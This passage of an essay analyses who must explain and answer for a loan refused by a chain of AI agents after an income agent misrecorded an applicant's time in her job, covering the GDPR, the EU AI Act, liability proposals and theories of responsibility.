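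With two years in the job, her score would have been exactly 50. The applicant can see at once that "three months" is wrong, and a letter from her employer would prove it. With the correct six years, her score would be 62. The Court of Justice says a national court could consider it sufficient to explain a result this way, by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed it. Lumbroso similarly suggests that agents record, for each important choice, a condition that would have reversed it.

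The words "actually applied" matter for agents. If the bank asks the loan agent why it refused, the reply might be fluent but no more reliable than the confession Jer Crane got about his deleted database. A letter citing the applicant's debts would be clear and concise, but it would not describe what happened.

If the applicant doubts the bank's letter, she can ask for the personal data the bank holds about her, which is a separate right under the GDPR. If the bank or the scoring firm says that further details are trade secrets or would reveal other people's data, it must give those details to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that such a blanket exclusion is not allowed.

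### Which agent made the decision?

The loan agent sent the refusal, but it only compared the applicant's score of 43 with the cutoff of 50. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The scoring firm might therefore owe the applicant an explanation too. It could honestly explain that she lost most of her points because of her short time in the job. But the bank supplied the figure for her time in the job, and the firm would have no reason to doubt it.

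The ruling also makes it harder for the bank to avoid the GDPR by having an officer approve every refusal. If the officer nearly always follows the score, a court could treat the score as the decision. Even if the officer reconsiders each case, Article 86 and the consumer credit rules can still apply.

Under the AI Act, it also matters whether the four agents count as one system or four. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that not every system in a field listed in Annex III is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and the bank might argue that the income agent does only that. But the exemption doesn't cover *profiling*, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. An agent that judges job stability is probably profiling. One that only copies figures from a statement might not be, although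 a copying error could be just as harmful.

### The scoring firm's logs

Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep logs only if they control them. The bank must keep its own agents' logs, and the scoring firm must keep the scoring agent's. Neither article requires them to use a common reference number or join their logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies this as a general problem with current rules, which assume one application and one transaction. Someone investigating a chain of agents has to combine logs from different agents and organisations, timed by different clocks.

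The scoring firm might also delete its logs after six months, in August 2028. If the applicant didn't ask for an explanation until September, the bank could still have its own logs, because financial services law may require it to keep them longer. But the bank might no longer be able to show how the scoring agent arrived at 43.

The bank can avoid much of this trouble through its contracts. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of its components, including tools and services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The article doesn't mention logs of individual decisions, so the bank should ask for them explicitly. Passi and Singh similarly recommend that deployers insist on access to the records relevant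 to an incident and on an independent review.

A bank that adapts another company's agent may be in a weaker position. If it buys an agent for answering customers' questions and then uses it to decide on loans, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider then has to share documentation and known weaknesses and give some technical access. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the terms of use could leave the bank with all the provider's duties and little help in meeting them.

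If the companies won't cooperate, a data protection authority can demand the information it needs from each of them. The applicant would have to complain first, and the authority would then have to match the two sets of logs.

### Explaining what nobody watched

Nobody at the bank watched the agents handle the application, and the law doesn't require anyone to. The officer could still reconstruct what happened if the bank kept the figures that the agents passed on. The officer can then change "three months" to "six years" and run the scoring agent again. If the score rises to 62, the officer can explain the refusal without knowing everything that happened inside the agents.

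One test is enough for a fixed formula, but the officer would have to repeat the test for an agent based on a language model. Suppose the agent refused the loan in 20 out of 20 runs with three months in the job and in only 1 out of 20 with six years. The length of employment would be a good explanation. If it instead refused in 12 runs with three months and 9 with six years, the officer could not honestly say that the length of employment had decided the matter. The bank might have to admit that the refusal depended partly on chance, and a customer or a court could reasonably ask why it used such a system for loans.

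The test also has to use the same version of every agent. If the scoring firm has replaced its model since February, a new run would test the new model and couldn't show why the old one gave her 43. For this reason, Ojewale and colleagues include model versions and settings in their proposed audit trail. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of the version.

### When agents choose other agents

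An explanation may get the applicant her loan, but she may also want compensation if, for example, she had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume that a person chose a particular AI system with an identifiable developer. In a chain of agents, one agent may pick other companies' agents while the task is running, so it is possible that no person chose that combination.

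She discusses three legal doctrines, mainly from American law, that this could strain:

- A manufacturer can be liable for a product with parts from other companies, but the courts usually assume that somebody chose the parts in advance.
- An employer can be liable for what its workers do, but it may be unclear on whose behalf the last agent in a chain was acting.
- Several companies can share liability for one harm, but a court that wants to divide it needs to know what each of them contributed.

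A California law, AB 316, already bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle how to divide liability if three companies' agents were involved.

The loan is an easier case than the ones she has in mind, because the bank chose the scoring firm and signed a contract with it. Her argument would apply more strongly if the loan agent could pick from ten scoring services for each applicant. The bank might then not know which firm had scored a given applicant.

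Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs at every handover between agents, a standard way to identify each agent's developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The log would be the most useful of these for the loan, because it would show that the income agent passed on "three months" and the scoring agent used the figure correctly, so the mistake was the bank's.

One of her options for dividing liability is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This gives a sensible result here, because the bank developed the loan agent. If a software company had developed it, that company would at first be presumed mainly responsible, even though the bank's income agent made the mistake, and would need the handover log to clear itself. Liability firebreaks, which fix in advance who pays for mistakes further down the chain, would avoid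 some of these disputes.

### Is anyone to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold the operator or manufacturer of a machine responsible because they can control it or at least predict what it will do. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn and change their own behaviour. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented what the machine did, it seems unfair to blame anyone, and the machine can't be blamed either.

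There is no such gap in the loan case. Companies often change their names, and the bank could have tested how the income agent handles this. It could also have told the agent to ask the customer whenever a salary seemed to come from a new employer. A gap would be more plausible if the agents had caused harm through a combination of steps that careful testing would not have revealed. Even then, someone at the bank had decided to let the agents refuse loans without a person checking the facts.

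The *problem of many hands* fits the loan better. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which large teams build from parts that other people wrote. In the loan case, everyone involved could say that their own part was reasonable. An engineer wrote the income agent's instructions, a manager set the limit at 50, the scoring firm decided how many points a long job is worth, and the officer let the refusal through.

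A good record can reduce this problem by showing that the error began with the income agent. But the engineer may have had only two days to write the instructions, and the manager may have cancelled the tests to save money. A trace of the loan would not include these circumstances, so the bank would have to record them separately.

The officer risks becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. The officer would absorb the blame and protect the agents and the bank, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If the officer reviews 150 refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours, there are three minutes for each, but reading the income agent's trace would take twenty. The bank could truthfully report that "the reviewer failed to detect the error", even though the officer never had a realistic chance of detecting it.

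The AI Act offers some protection against this because it requires the bank to give its overseers training, authority and support, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who also have enough time and knowledge of the field. To follow this recommendation, a bank might have the officer check 20 refusals a day thoroughly instead of approving 150.

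### The bank as an employer

One can also argue for a simpler view, that the bank is answerable for its agents as an employer is for its employees. If a delivery driver runs into a cyclist at work, the employer usually has to pay, even if it didn't authorise the mistake and nobody can explain why the driver looked away. On this view, the bank is answerable because it chose to use the agents, profits from the loans and, unlike the applicant, can test the agents, insure itself and negotiate with its suppliers.

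The comparison seems right to me as a principle for deciding who should pay, though it isn't exact in law, because an employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongdoing and an AI agent is not a person who can break the law. The principle also gives the bank a good reason to keep records, since without them it might not be able to recover its losses from a supplier at fault. The explanation rules already work much like this, because the applicant can go to the bank whichever agent made the mistake.

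Applicants still need explanations even if the bank is answerable. An injured cyclist knows that something has gone wrong, but the applicant knows only that the bank has refused her a loan, which banks are generally free to do. Until somebody tells her about the "three months", she has no reason to think there is anything to compensate. The income agent could make the same mistake with every one of her colleagues at the renamed company who applied for a loan, and if none of them asked why, the bank might never have to answer for it.
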